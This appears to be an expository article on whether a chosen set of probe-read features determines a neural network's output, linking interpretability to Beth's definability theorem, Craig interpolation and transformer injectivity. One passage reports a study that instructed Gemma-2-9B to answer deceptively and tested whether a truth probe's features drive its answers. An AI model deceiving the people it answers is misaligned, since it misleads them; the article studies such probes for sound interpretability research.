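# Whether a chosen set of internal features determines an AI system's outputs: sufficiency tests for probes

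## What does it mean for a set of features to determine a model's output?

A neural network computes its output in stages. A language model, for example, splits text into word fragments called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how networks work internally, have found many quantities in activations that a person can name, such as whether a statement is false or whether a text is in French. Whether a few of these quantities determine the network's output is a separate and harder question, because the activations contain thousands of other numbers that may also matter.

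### Activations, features and probes

A network can be split at one layer into an early part and a late part. The early part turns an input into an activation h, a list of d numbers, and the late part, g, turns h into the output g(h). If the late part receives nothing except h, the whole activation trivially determines the output. The question is how much of h one can ignore without changing the output.

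The whole activation at a layer covers every token in the text. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, hold a list of d numbers for each token at each layer, and later layers carry information from one token's list to another's. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the full state at a layer as a table of d by T numbers, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, worked with lists of 5,376 numbers in the model Gemma 4 31B, so a prompt of a thousand tokens has more than five million numbers at a single layer. Researchers often probe only the final token's list, which leaves out the numbers at every other token. The state at one layer also fixes the probabilities of the next token only. To write the token after that, the model runs its early layers again on the longer text, so a claim about a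 whole answer involves more than one activation.

A feature is any quantity that can be computed from the activation h. Often it is the component of h along one direction, a weighted sum w1h1 + w2h2 + … + wdhd. A probe is a small function, usually linear like this sum, that researchers train to read a feature. For example, they collect activations for statements labelled true and false, then adjust the weights until the sum is high for one group and low for the other. A linear probe thus locates a concept as a vector in the space of activations (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for structures that both predict a concept and have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. The looser definition suits the present question better because it does not assume that features affect the output.

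A feature set, written P(h), consists of k chosen features. The remainder is everything else in the activation. If ten linear probes read an activation of 5,376 numbers, the remainder can vary in at least 5,366 independent directions without changing any probe's reading.

### Same readings, same output

A set of features determines a model's output if any two states in scope that agree on every chosen feature lead to the same output. If P(h) is the feature readings for state h and g(h) is the resulting output, then P(h) = P(h′) must imply g(h) = g(h′) for all h and h′ in scope. One pair of states with the same readings and different outputs refutes the claim that the features determine the output, but finding pairs that match on both does not prove it.

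In logic, the same notion is called implicit definability. As *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) defines it, a set of basic statements implicitly defines another statement p if any two admissible situations that agree on the set also agree on p. The definition does not require a formula that computes p from the set, though logic has theorems on when one must exist.

A model whose activation has only three numbers, h1, h2 and h3, illustrates most of the possible cases. Its score is 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3, and it answers yes when the score is positive and no otherwise. Two probes read h1 and h2 exactly, so the remainder is h3.

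| State (h1, h2, h3) | 2h1 − h2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0 | +0.1 | yes |
| (0.5, 1, −1) | 0 | −0.1 | no |
| (3, 1, 1) | 5 | 5.1 | yes |
| (3, 1, −1) | 5 | 4.9 | yes |

The top two states have the same probe readings, 0.5 and 1, but produce opposite answers. This counterexample pair shows that the two probes do not determine the answer over all possible activations, even though h3's weight is one-twentieth of h1's.

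Suppose now that h3 always stays between −1 and 1, so it can shift the score by at most 0.1 either way. The answer is yes wherever 2h1 − h2 is above 0.1 and no wherever it is below −0.1. In the strip between, the probes don't settle the answer. The width of the strip depends on the range of h3 as well as its weight. If h3 could run from −50 to 50, the strip would extend to 5 on either side of zero and include the state (3, 1, −1), which lies outside the narrower strip. Logicians call this partial success local dependence. In the logic of functional dependence in *Logics of Dependence and Independence* (2021), a set of variables can fix another variable locally, at one assignment of values, and global dependence means local dependence at every assignment.

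Suppose instead that h3 equals h1 in all the data anyone has collected. The score is then 2.1h1 − h2, and the two probes determine it exactly. The counterexample pair no longer applies, since neither of its states has h3 = h1, and a test on a million data points would show no errors. But if an unusual prompt produces the state (0.5, 1, −1), the rule that fitted the data gives +0.05 and predicts yes, while the true score is −0.1. The error can't be detected from the probe readings.

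Real probes have a similar problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe whose readout collapsed outside the kind of episode it was fitted on, while a probe fitted on a mixture of contexts still recovered the truth perfectly. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) has a plainer example from models that control robots. If a red mug was the only target object in the training data, a probe meant to read the target's position may read the mug's position instead, whatever the target is.

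### Scope, target and tolerance

A claim that features determine an output must therefore specify which states it covers. The scope can be a list of prompts, a distribution of inputs, or all possible activations, including ones that no prompt would produce. *On Dependence Logic* (2013) calls the corresponding formal object a "team", a set of assignments relative to which some variables totally determine others. Removing states from the scope never breaks determination, but adding a single state can, so features may determine the output on a short list of prompts and fail to do so over all activations.

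The target, meaning the aspect of the output that the features must determine, matters just as much. It may be the model's top answer, the full probability distribution over next tokens, or a property such as "refuses". Features that determine the full distribution exactly also determine the top answer. If approximation is allowed, however, features can nearly determine the distribution without determining the top answer, or determine the top answer while the distribution varies widely. Let the three-number model turn its score s into a probability of yes by the usual logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−s). The counterexample pair then has probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%. The answer flips, yet the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero when they are equal, is only about 0.005 nats. Conversely, if h3 may take any value, the states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −40)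 share both readings and the answer yes, but their probabilities of yes are 99.3% and 73.1%. A coarse property such as refusal is easier to determine than exact wording, because many different outputs share it. It is easier still for features to support a one-sided claim that certain readings rule out a class of outputs, which is often enough for a safety purpose.

A tolerance sets how close two outputs must be to count as the same. With h3 between −1 and 1, any two states with equal readings have scores within 0.2 of each other, so the probes determine the score to within 0.2 everywhere in that scope, including the strip where they fail to determine the answer. Empirical work usually sets a tolerance on an average. Under the reporting standard in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, for instance, a proposed set of components should reproduce the behaviour at 70% or more of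 the full model's level when everything else in the model is knocked out. But Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit, a small subnetwork meant to explain how a model does a task, can approximate the model well on average over the task and poorly on individual inputs.

We also need to decide in advance how to read the features. If a monitor reports only whether h1 and h2 are positive, it gives the same report for (3, 1, 0), where the answer is yes, and (0.1, 1, 0), where it is no. The exact values of two features may nearly determine the answer even if knowing only whether each is positive tells us very little about it.

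### Encoding, predicting and fixing

It is common to say that a model "represents" something, and the phrase covers at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the activation h encodes the feature, meaning that some decoder can recover it from h, and even this depends on the decoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through two independent on-off features stored in one number, h = f1 − f2. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second errs only when both are on, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are. A linear probe can therefore perform poorly even when the information is present. A probe can also recover information that the model does not use. *Loss-Invariant Projections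 as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) considers the last step of a network, a prediction p = Wh with fewer outputs than h has entries. W necessarily discards some directions of h, so a probe can read information along them that has no effect on the prediction.

A stronger claim is that someone who knows only the features' readings can predict the model's output. The features are predictively sufficient if the remainder adds nothing to that prediction. Predictive sufficiency is a claim about the data at hand. In the toy data where h3 equals h1, the rule 2.1h3 − h2 predicts the score perfectly, although h3 contributes almost nothing to the score. If we raise h3 by 1 and leave h1 alone, the rule predicts a rise of 2.1, but the score rises by 0.1.

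Features are causally sufficient if the output stays the same when their readings are held fixed and the rest of the model's internal state is changed. Observation alone cannot establish this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the gap between observational and causal evidence. If activations at a layer correlate with refusing, refusal can be decoded at that layer. If replacing an activation changes the refusal rate, the activation has an effect under the tested conditions. It is a stronger claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt, and even that claim does not extend to other prompts without further assumptions.

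Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also drive the model's answers. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False margin was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Subtracting features on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Subtracting features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and subtracting random features flipped 1%. The contrast was smaller when the team ranked features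 on half the statements and tested on the other half, with shared features flipping 12.2% and probe-only features 8.5%. The edit changed the next-token distribution only slightly, by a mean KL divergence of 0.11 nats, so a researcher who had targeted the full distribution with a loose tolerance might have called the output unchanged.

Part of a model can also influence its output when a probe reads little from that part. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the object tokens drove the prediction, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe read the count accurately from the same tokens, but they no longer influenced the output.

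Papers do not always distinguish between these claims. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half allow a stronger reading than the method supports. That figure is rough because AI models labelled the claims, and one model's labels gave a share of 53.5% on one pass and 41.9% on another.

### Sufficiency and necessity

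A set of features determines a model's output if those features are sufficient to produce it. The features are necessary if removing them changes the output. Researchers usually test necessity by ablation, replacing part of the activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Sufficiency and necessity are easy to confuse, and Mechanistic Validity lists showing necessity without testing sufficiency as the common failure in this area.

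At the state (3, 1, 1), the answer is yes. Setting h1 to zero gives a score of −0.9 and the answer no, so h1 is necessary there. Setting h2 to zero gives 6.1, which is still a yes, so h2 is not necessary there. But h2 still belongs in the feature set, because h1 alone does not determine the answer. The state (3, 7, 1) has the same h1 and a score of −0.9, so the answer is no. An ablation tests one replacement at one state, while determination is a condition on every pair of states in the scope.

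If a model stores the same fact redundantly in two places and can use either copy, each copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that redundant pathways in trained networks can make a feature the model uses look dispensable under ablation. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe the opposite case, a model that outputs the exclusive-or of m independent fair coin flips, that is, whether an odd number of them came up heads. Changing the result of any one flip always changes the output, but someone who knows all the flips except one can only guess the output. They use the example to distinguish concepts that are merely related to a prediction from concepts that are sufficient for it. It is also a reason not to infer from a long list of relevant features that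 the list is nearly complete.

Experiments on larger models show that necessity and sufficiency do not always occur together in the same example. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested a vision-language model on naming capital cities, using only cases where it answered wrongly when a plain grey image replaced the real one. Restoring only the activation components that represented the country recovered about 85% of the answers, but those components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples.

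## What does logic say about determination, and when does it yield an explicit rule?

Suppose a team has shown that a few probe readings determine whether a model refuses a request. The team would still want to know which readings lead to a refusal. Logicians call determination in the previous section's sense implicit, and call it explicit when someone can state a rule that computes the output from the readings. Explicit determination implies implicit determination, because a rule gives the same answer whenever the readings are the same. The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that the converse holds in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". His result applies to neural networks, but the rule it yields can be as hard to read as the network itself.

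### A lookup table always exists

In one weak sense, determination always comes with a rule. Goranko and Kuusisto (2016) prove in *Logics for Propositional Determinacy and Independence* that features determine an output on a set of states exactly when some function F gives each state's output from its feature readings. To build F, take each combination of readings that occurs in the set and let F return the output of any state in the set with that combination. All such states have the same output, so the choice does not matter. F may return anything for combinations that never occur.

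This function is a lookup table, and we may learn little from it. One example is a small database in *A Simple Logic of Functional Dependence* (Baltag and van Benthem, 2021) that lists every restaurant in a small town.

| Location | Price | Food | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | Cheap | Italian | Hasta La Pasta |
| Center | Moderate | Italian | Roma |
| East | Expensive | Dutch | Wilde Zwider |
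| South | Moderate | Indonesian | Mama Makan |
| West | Cheap | Indonesian | Bunga Mawar |
| West | Expensive | Dutch | Greetje |

Price and location together determine the restaurant, because no two rows share both. Food does not determine price, since one Italian restaurant is moderate and the other is cheap. But food does determine price locally at the two Dutch rows, which are both expensive. The table also shows one-sided determination. Only Dutch restaurants are expensive, so knowing that the food is Italian is enough to rule out an expensive meal, though not to determine the price.

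Three prices and four locations make twelve combinations, of which six occur. Baltag and van Benthem leave their function undefined on the rest, so it gives no name for a cheap restaurant in the East. If a second cheap restaurant opened in the West, price and location would no longer determine the name. Similarly, a lookup table that researchers compile from a list of prompts is undefined for any combination of feature values that those prompts don't produce, and adding a new prompt could mean that the features no longer determine the output.

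Dependence obeys three laws. Every variable determines itself (reflexivity), adding variables to a set never stops it from determining something (monotonicity), and if X determines Y and Y determines Z, then X determines Z (transitivity). Baltag and van Benthem prove that any relation with these three properties is the dependence relation of some table. So if we know only which feature sets determine which others, we can use the three laws to derive every other dependence that must hold.

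One extra law holds if every variable has only two values. If x determines y and y determines z, then y also determines x or z also determines y. This is because a two-valued variable can determine another only if the two always agree or always disagree, unless the second never changes. So a single yes-or-no probe can be sufficient for a refusal decision that varies only if it is, in effect, a copy of the decision or its opposite.

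### Padoa's method

Beth wanted a definition, not just a lookup table. A definition here is a formula that uses only certain permitted terms and gives the right answer in every situation a theory allows. A theory is a set of sentences, and it allows the situations in which all of them are true. (Logicians call these situations "models", a term unrelated to language models.) Ebbinghaus's article *Beth definability theorem* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the order of the real numbers as an example. The usual axioms mention addition, multiplication and order, but addition and multiplication leave only one possible order. We can also define the order explicitly, because x ≤ y exactly when some number z satisfies x + z² = y.

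In 1900, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a term cannot be defined using only certain other terms. The method is to find two situations that the theory allows, with the same objects and the same facts about the permitted terms, in which the term to be defined applies differently. In *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, ten Cate and Comer (2025) illustrate this with "taller than" and "tallest". "Tallest" is easy to define using "taller than", since the tallest person is the one nobody is taller than. An example with three people, a, b and c, shows that "taller than" cannot be defined using only "tallest". In one situation, a is taller than b and b is taller than c. In the other, a is taller than c and c is taller than b. The tallest person is a in both, so any formula that mentions only "tallest" gives the same result in both. But b is taller than c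 only in the first, so no such formula can define "taller than".

The pair of network states in the previous section's counterexample is an application of Padoa's method, with network states in place of situations. Both states had readings of 0.5 and 1 but opposite answers, so no formula using only those two readings could compute the answer for all activations.

Padoa's method clearly never gives a false result. Beth proved that in first-order logic it also never misses a case, so if there is no definition, some pair of situations proves it. Beth's theorem is usually stated in the equivalent positive form. If the permitted terms fix another term in every situation that a first-order theory allows, the theory implies an explicit definition of that term.

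### How the proof produces a definition

The usual proof uses a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1957. Craig proved that whenever a statement A implies a statement B, there is a statement C, called an interpolant, such that A implies C, C implies B, and C uses only terms that occur in both A and B. In an example from ten Cate and Comer, A is "there are cats, and all cats are big and green" and B is "some big thing is a cat or a dog". One interpolant is "there is a big cat". It leaves out "green", which occurs only in A, and "dog", which occurs only in B.

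Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2026), in their chapter on propositional logic, give a small example of how an interpolant becomes a definition. We can read it as a toy account of refusal. The letter p stands for "the model refuses", q and r for two probes being on, and s for a hidden unit being on that no probe reads. The theory has three rules:

- If p, then q and r.
- If q and s, then p.
- If r, then s.

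Only q and r are permitted terms. To find out whether they fix p, we write a second copy of the rules in which p and s become p′ and s′, and q and r keep their names. The two copies describe two states that have the same probe readings but may differ in other ways.

Suppose the first state refuses, so p is true. By the first rule, q and r are true, and they're also true of the second state because the two states share them. Then s′ is true by the copied third rule, and p′ is true by the copied second rule, so the second state refuses too. The same argument works in the other direction, so two states with the same readings always agree on refusal.

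To extract the rule, let A be "the three rules hold, and p" and let B be "if the three copied rules hold, then p′". We have seen that A implies B. They share only the letters q and r, so by Craig's theorem there is an interpolant in q and r alone. To find it, we work out what A implies about q and r for each value of s. If s is false, the third rule makes r false, but p and the first rule make r true, so this case is impossible. If s is true, q and r must both be true. The interpolant C is therefore "q and r".

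Since A implies C, the three rules imply that if p, then q and r. Since C implies B, the copied rules imply that if q and r, then p′. C contains no primed letters, so we can remove the primes from the second statement to get "if q and r, then p". Together, these two statements imply that the model refuses exactly when both probes are on.

If we delete the third rule, the remaining two no longer give a definition. Both rules hold in the state where p, q, r and s are all true, and in the state where q and r are true but p and s are false. These states have the same readings but only one refuses, so they are a pair of the kind Padoa described.

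The proof for first-order logic follows the same steps, with one addition because a first-order theory may have infinitely many sentences, while a proof uses only finitely many. To build the interpolant, ten Cate and Comer start from a proof that A and the negation of B contradict each other, label each line by which of the two statements it came from, and assemble the interpolant from the places where the two sides conflict.

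The toy example also shows why a correct definition need not describe a mechanism. Under the second rule, q and s trigger a refusal, and r matters only because it comes with s. If a researcher switched s off by hand and left both probes on, the state would break the third rule and the definition would no longer apply. The definition is reliable as long as the third rule holds, so that rule has the same role as the assumption that h3 equals h1 in the previous section.

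### Permitted terms, databases and flights

Beth's original theorem lets the definition use every term of the theory except the one being defined. In a network, those terms would be all the numbers in the activation, which are obviously sufficient. The *projective* version allows any chosen subset of the terms. If the chosen terms fix another term in every situation that a first-order theory allows, a first-order formula in the chosen terms alone defines it. The proof is the same, except that every term outside the subset gets a new name in the second copy. The toy example was already projective, since it excluded s.

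Database researchers face the same problem when they want to answer a question about a whole database using only some reports drawn from it, called views. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu distinguish two conditions in *Views and Queries*. The views *determine* the question if any two databases with the same views give it the same answer. The question has a *rewriting* if some query, applied to the views alone, always returns the right answer. The distinction also matters for privacy, where the aim is to publish views that do not determine the answer to a secret question.

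A rewriting can be surprisingly indirect. ten Cate and Comer mention a case that we can put in terms of flights. One list contains every pair of cities connected by a trip of exactly three flights, and another contains every pair connected by exactly four. Do the lists determine which cities are connected by exactly five? No sum of threes and fours makes five, but the answer is yes. You can get from x to y in five flights exactly when there is a city u such that

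- four flights take you from x to u, and
- every city that is three flights from u is four flights from y.

If there is a five-flight trip from x to y, let u be the last stop before y. Any city with a three-flight trip to u then has a four-flight trip to y. Conversely, suppose there is a four-flight trip from x to some city u with this property. The first stop on that trip is three flights from u, so it has a four-flight trip to y, which gives x a five-flight trip to y. The lists can be defined using only "and" and "there is", but the rule that combines them also needs "every".

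According to *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2015), database researchers assumed for many years that determination and rewriting were equivalent for such simple queries. Segoufin and Vianu published a proof of this in 2005. Two years later, with Nash, they found the error and gave a counterexample, in which simple views determine a simple query that no simple rewriting can compute. Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether simple views determine a simple query if databases may be infinite.

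Beth's theorem also fails if we consider only finite databases. If infinite ones are allowed, Nash and colleagues use Craig's theorem to show that whenever first-order views determine a first-order query, the query has a first-order rewriting in terms of those views. Over finite databases, a language that could express all such rewritings would have to express every computable query.

An example discussed by ten Cate and Comer shows how a finite structure can fix an answer that no first-order formula expresses. Consider finite family trees in which everyone has either two children or none, and everyone without children is in the same generation. The tree fixes whether the number of generations below the root is even. If we also put all the people in an arbitrary order, a first-order sentence can express this property. The order makes one child in each pair of siblings "first" and the other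 "second", and we count the root as first. The number of generations is even exactly when the path that starts at the root and alternates second, first, second, first ends at a first child. The answer is the same for any ordering, but no first-order sentence that uses only "child" and "descendant" gives it.

Some restricted languages avoid the problem. For guarded negation, a fragment of first-order logic, *Some Model Theory of Guarded Negation* (2020) derives a rewriting within the same fragment, even over finite structures.

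### Supervenience

Philosophers call determination supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B if, in the usual slogan, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In the standard example, if mental properties supervene on physical ones, two people who are physically identical must also be mentally identical.

Some philosophers think that the physical facts settle the mental facts but doubt that anyone can define "pain" in physical terms. Beth's theorem seems to rule that position out. If we state the relation between the two in a first-order theory, and the physical facts settle the mental facts in every situation the theory allows, a definition must exist. In *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, van Benthem (2025) considers several replies. One is that the philosophical debate does not come with a first-order theory, so someone has to argue for introducing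 one. Another is to adopt a logic in which Beth's theorem fails, though avoiding the theorem is not a good enough reason to do so.

A third reply accepts the definition but denies that it does any harm. A definition is always easy to write in second-order logic, where formulas can include "there is a property such that". It has the form "there are properties that, put in place of the terms we are not allowed to use, satisfy the theory and make the defined term apply". Van Benthem considers this kind of reduction harmless. He adds that even a first-order definition may be too unwieldy for people to grasp, in which case the reduction is hardly a constraint.

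The same gap between determination and an explicit rule appears in physics. The logician Richard Montague called a theory deterministic if any two histories that agree at one time also agree at later times, and he used the theorems of Beth and Craig to obtain formulas for the later state. According to van Benthem, he noted that it is easy for some function to connect earlier and later states. Calculating the later state requires a definition that works for every history.

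### A network as a theory

To apply Beth's theorem to a network, we need to describe the network in formulas. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) proves that this is possible for a broad class of networks. The proof goes through the network one unit at a time. The input is definable by a formula over the real numbers, and if the numbers that enter a unit and the operation it performs are definable, then its result is definable too.

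| In logic | In a network |
|---|---|
| Theory | Formulas for the late layers, the probes and the scope |
| Situation that the theory allows | One internal state with its readings and output |
| Permitted terms | The probe readings, plus ordinary arithmetic |
| Term to be defined | The output |
| Padoa's pair of situations | Counterexample pair |
| Explicit definition | A formula that gives the output from the readings |

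With this description, we can write a definition without Beth's proof. Let r be the list of readings. The output is y exactly when some state h in scope satisfies P(h) = r and g(h) = y. If the features determine the output, only one y fits. The formula refers only to r, y and arithmetic, because h stands for some list of numbers rather than the network's actual state.

In the three-number model from the previous section, with the scope restricted to states where h3 = h1, the formula for the score is that there are numbers h1, h2 and h3 such that h1 = r1, h2 = r2, h3 = h1 and y = 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3. Substitution turns this into a useful rule, y = 2.1r1 − r2. For a language model, the formula is that there are thousands of numbers that give these readings and that the late layers, written out in full, turn into this output. This definition is correct, but it is just the network in another notation.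 Like the second-order definitions that van Benthem calls harmless, it reintroduces the forbidden terms with a "there is".

If the probes are linear and the claim covers all possible activations, there is a more practical rule. For any readings that can occur, we can use linear algebra to find a state h that has them, then run the late layers on h. This gives the right output because every state with the same readings gives the same output. The rule is much shorter than a lookup table, though it still contains all the late layers. If the claim covers only the states that real prompts produce, h may not be one of them, and then its output may be wrong.

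The role of counterexamples carries over best from logic. One pair of states that match on the chosen features but produce different outputs refutes every possible rule in those features, however complicated. Failing to find a simple rule is weak evidence against determination, since a rule may exist and be very long.

### What Beth's theorem does not give

Beth's theorem requires the permitted terms to fix the output in every situation that a theory allows. An experiment on one network and one set of prompts establishes much less, and supports only a lookup table. A rule that holds in one network may also fail in another. Suppose a team trains the same architecture repeatedly from different random starting points. In some of the networks, a certain probe is on exactly when the model refuses, and in the others it is on exactly when the model complies. The probe determines refusal within each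 network, but no single rule covers them all. Van Benthem describes a theorem for a closely related case. If a term is fixed only within each situation, in a precise sense, the theory implies a finite list of definitions, at least one of which is right in each situation, but it may not imply any single definition.

The theorem also counts two situations as agreeing only if they agree exactly, whereas most experiments on networks accept small differences or occasional errors. Van Benthem asks whether there are versions that allow exceptions or probabilities. Versions for continuous quantities already exist. *Model theory of C\*-algebras* (2016) uses a Beth theorem for a logic with continuous truth values, and *Beth definability and the Stone-Weierstrass Theorem* (2020) derives a classic result on approximating continuous functions from another Beth theorem.

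The failure over finite structures matters less for a single network when the length of the text is fixed. The network then has only finitely many possible states, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A finite list of cases always counts as a definition. The difficulty arises when one first-order rule has to cover texts of every length, since each additional token makes the structure larger, as each generation does in the family trees.

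For a fixed length, the main problem is the size of the rule. Ten probe readings stored at 16 bits each amount to 160 yes-or-no facts. If these facts determine whether the model refuses, propositional logic guarantees that some formula in them expresses refusal, but a complete lookup table would have 2^160 rows, or about 10^48. The method we used to find the interpolant in the toy example would not help, because it tries every combination of the hidden facts. The toy example had one hidden fact, s, which gave two cases. Gemma 4 31B holds 5,376 numbers for one token at one layer, which would give 2^86,016 cases at 16 bits each.

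According to Koopmann and colleagues, every known method for computing propositional interpolants produces exponentially long formulas in the worst case. Most specialists believe that short interpolants do not always exist, but they had no proof when the chapter was written. Daniele Mundici showed in 1984 why the question is hard. If short interpolants always existed, small circuits could solve every yes-or-no problem whose answer, either way, has a proof that is easy to check. One such problem is whether a number has a factor below a given size, which underlies much of modern cryptography. A proof that these circuits do not exist would settle the P versus NP question.

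The situation is worse in first-order logic. When one formula implies another, no computable function of their lengths gives an upper limit on the length of their shortest interpolant. ten Cate and Comer cite this result from Harvey Friedman's 1976 paper on the complexity of explicit definitions. The proof of Beth's theorem obtains the definition from an interpolant, so it gives no computable limit on the length of the definition either.

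## What changes when activations are continuous and have thousands of dimensions?

In Beth's theorem, two states agree only if they match exactly. That suits yes-or-no facts, but activations consist of real numbers, and two real numbers from a long calculation are almost never equal. On a list of prompts, even a probe with random weights therefore determines the output exactly. Determining a language model's full output across every possible activation, however, can take thousands of probes.

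### One random probe is enough for any list of prompts

Suppose a team records the activations from a million prompts and computes the reading of a linear probe with random weights on each one. With probability one, no two different activations have the same reading. No two prompts can then have the same reading but different outputs, so this meaningless probe determines the model's refusals, top answers and full next-token distribution on all million prompts.

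A probe with weights w gives two different activations h and h′ the same reading only if w is perpendicular to h − h′. In three dimensions, the directions perpendicular to a given one form a plane. In d dimensions, they form a flat set with d − 1 dimensions, which has no volume. A million activations make about 500 billion pairs, so there are at most that many of these flat sets, and their combined volume is still zero. If the team draws w from a normal distribution, or any other distribution with a density, w lies outside all of them with probability one, and each activation gets a different reading. The same holds for a countably infinite set of activations, such as those from all texts of finite length, because countably many sets of zero volume have zero volume in total.

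The three-number model from the first section, whose score is 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3, gives a small example. A probe with the arbitrary weights −0.3, −0.8 and 0.5 gives the following values for the model's four states.

| State (h1, h2, h3) | Random probe's reading | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −1) | −2.20 | 4.9 | yes |
| (0.5, 1, −1) | −1.45 | −0.1 | no |
| (3, 1, 1) | −1.20 | 5.1 | yes |
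| (0.5, 1, 1) | −0.45 | +0.1 | yes |

All four readings differ, so the probe determines the answer on these states, even though its weight on h1 has the wrong sign. h1 and h2 together do not determine the answer. If we added the state (1.5, 1, −0.4), the probe would no longer determine it either, because the new state has the same reading as one of the four, −1.45, but its answer is yes instead of no. A list of prompts almost never contains such a state, because two readings would have to match in every decimal place.

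### Different prompts, different activations

A single reading can even identify the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer language model is almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token.

The proof resembles the one for a random probe, with the model's weights in place of the probe's. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct a setting of the weights at which the distance is not zero, so it can be zero only on a set without volume. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so random initial weights avoid every collision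 with probability one. A step of gradient descent cannot turn a region of weight space that has volume into a set without volume, so training does not create collisions either.

The theorem requires the network's components to be smooth and its weights to be real numbers with unlimited digits. Anyone can also build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same initial list of numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to every layer but notes that the argument for training does not cover common practices such as gradient clipping or low-precision updates.

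Experiments agree with the theory so far. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. The two closest activations at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a collision. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among the resulting activations, by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model.

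Because of injectivity, among states that prompts produce, the last token's activation at a middle layer fixes the prompt and therefore the output. This holds even though the later layers also use the activations of earlier tokens. Some decoder could recover any fact about the prompt from that activation. So, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, if a probe fails to read something from a last-token activation, the reason is not that the information is missing.

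A decoder can exist and still be hard to find. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt one token at a time from the activations at every position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from the small model GPT-2, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a different search on GPT-2 that picks a token only after the optimisation has finished. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts when it considered 2,000 candidates for each token, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Every prompt had a unique answer, including those the search missed. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), a language model is almost guaranteed to be invertible on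 a finite dataset, partly because its outputs have so many dimensions. The paper therefore proposes a stricter definition, under which the inverse must also be feasible to find and compute.

The same freedom undermines some experiments that intervene on a model. To show that a network implements a certain algorithm, researchers can fit a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, copy a variable from one input's run to another's, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with arbitrarily complicated maps, and under assumptions that include injectivity, a network that solves a task passes this test for any algorithm that solves it. In their experiments, even language models with random weights passed. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found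 a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". These models can't do that, but copying the variable produced the predicted name every time.

They note that the problem does not arise if the map must be linear. But linearity is not enough to protect a sufficiency claim, because the random probe is also linear, and the excess freedom is in the rule that turns its reading into an output.

### What rounding changes

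Computers store numbers with limited precision, which weakens the argument but does not remove the problem. A 16-bit reading has at most 65,536 possible values, so among a million prompts, many must share a reading. But a few more random probes are enough to separate them. If 32-bit readings were spread evenly over their possible values, about one pair among 100,000 prompts would share a reading on a single random probe. With two probes, the chance that any pair would match on both is less than one in a billion.

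Von Strauss works out how much a whole activation can be rounded without making two different activations identical. The margin of a set of activations is the distance between the two closest ones. Rounding can't merge any two if it moves each by less than half the margin, but larger moves could merge the closest two. Rounding each entry to a grid with spacing δ moves an activation of d numbers by at most √d · δ/2, so any spacing below the margin divided by √d is safe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers per token, so √d is 64 and any spacing below 1/64 of the margin is safe.

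Von Strauss tested prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions in this model at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, not the activations.

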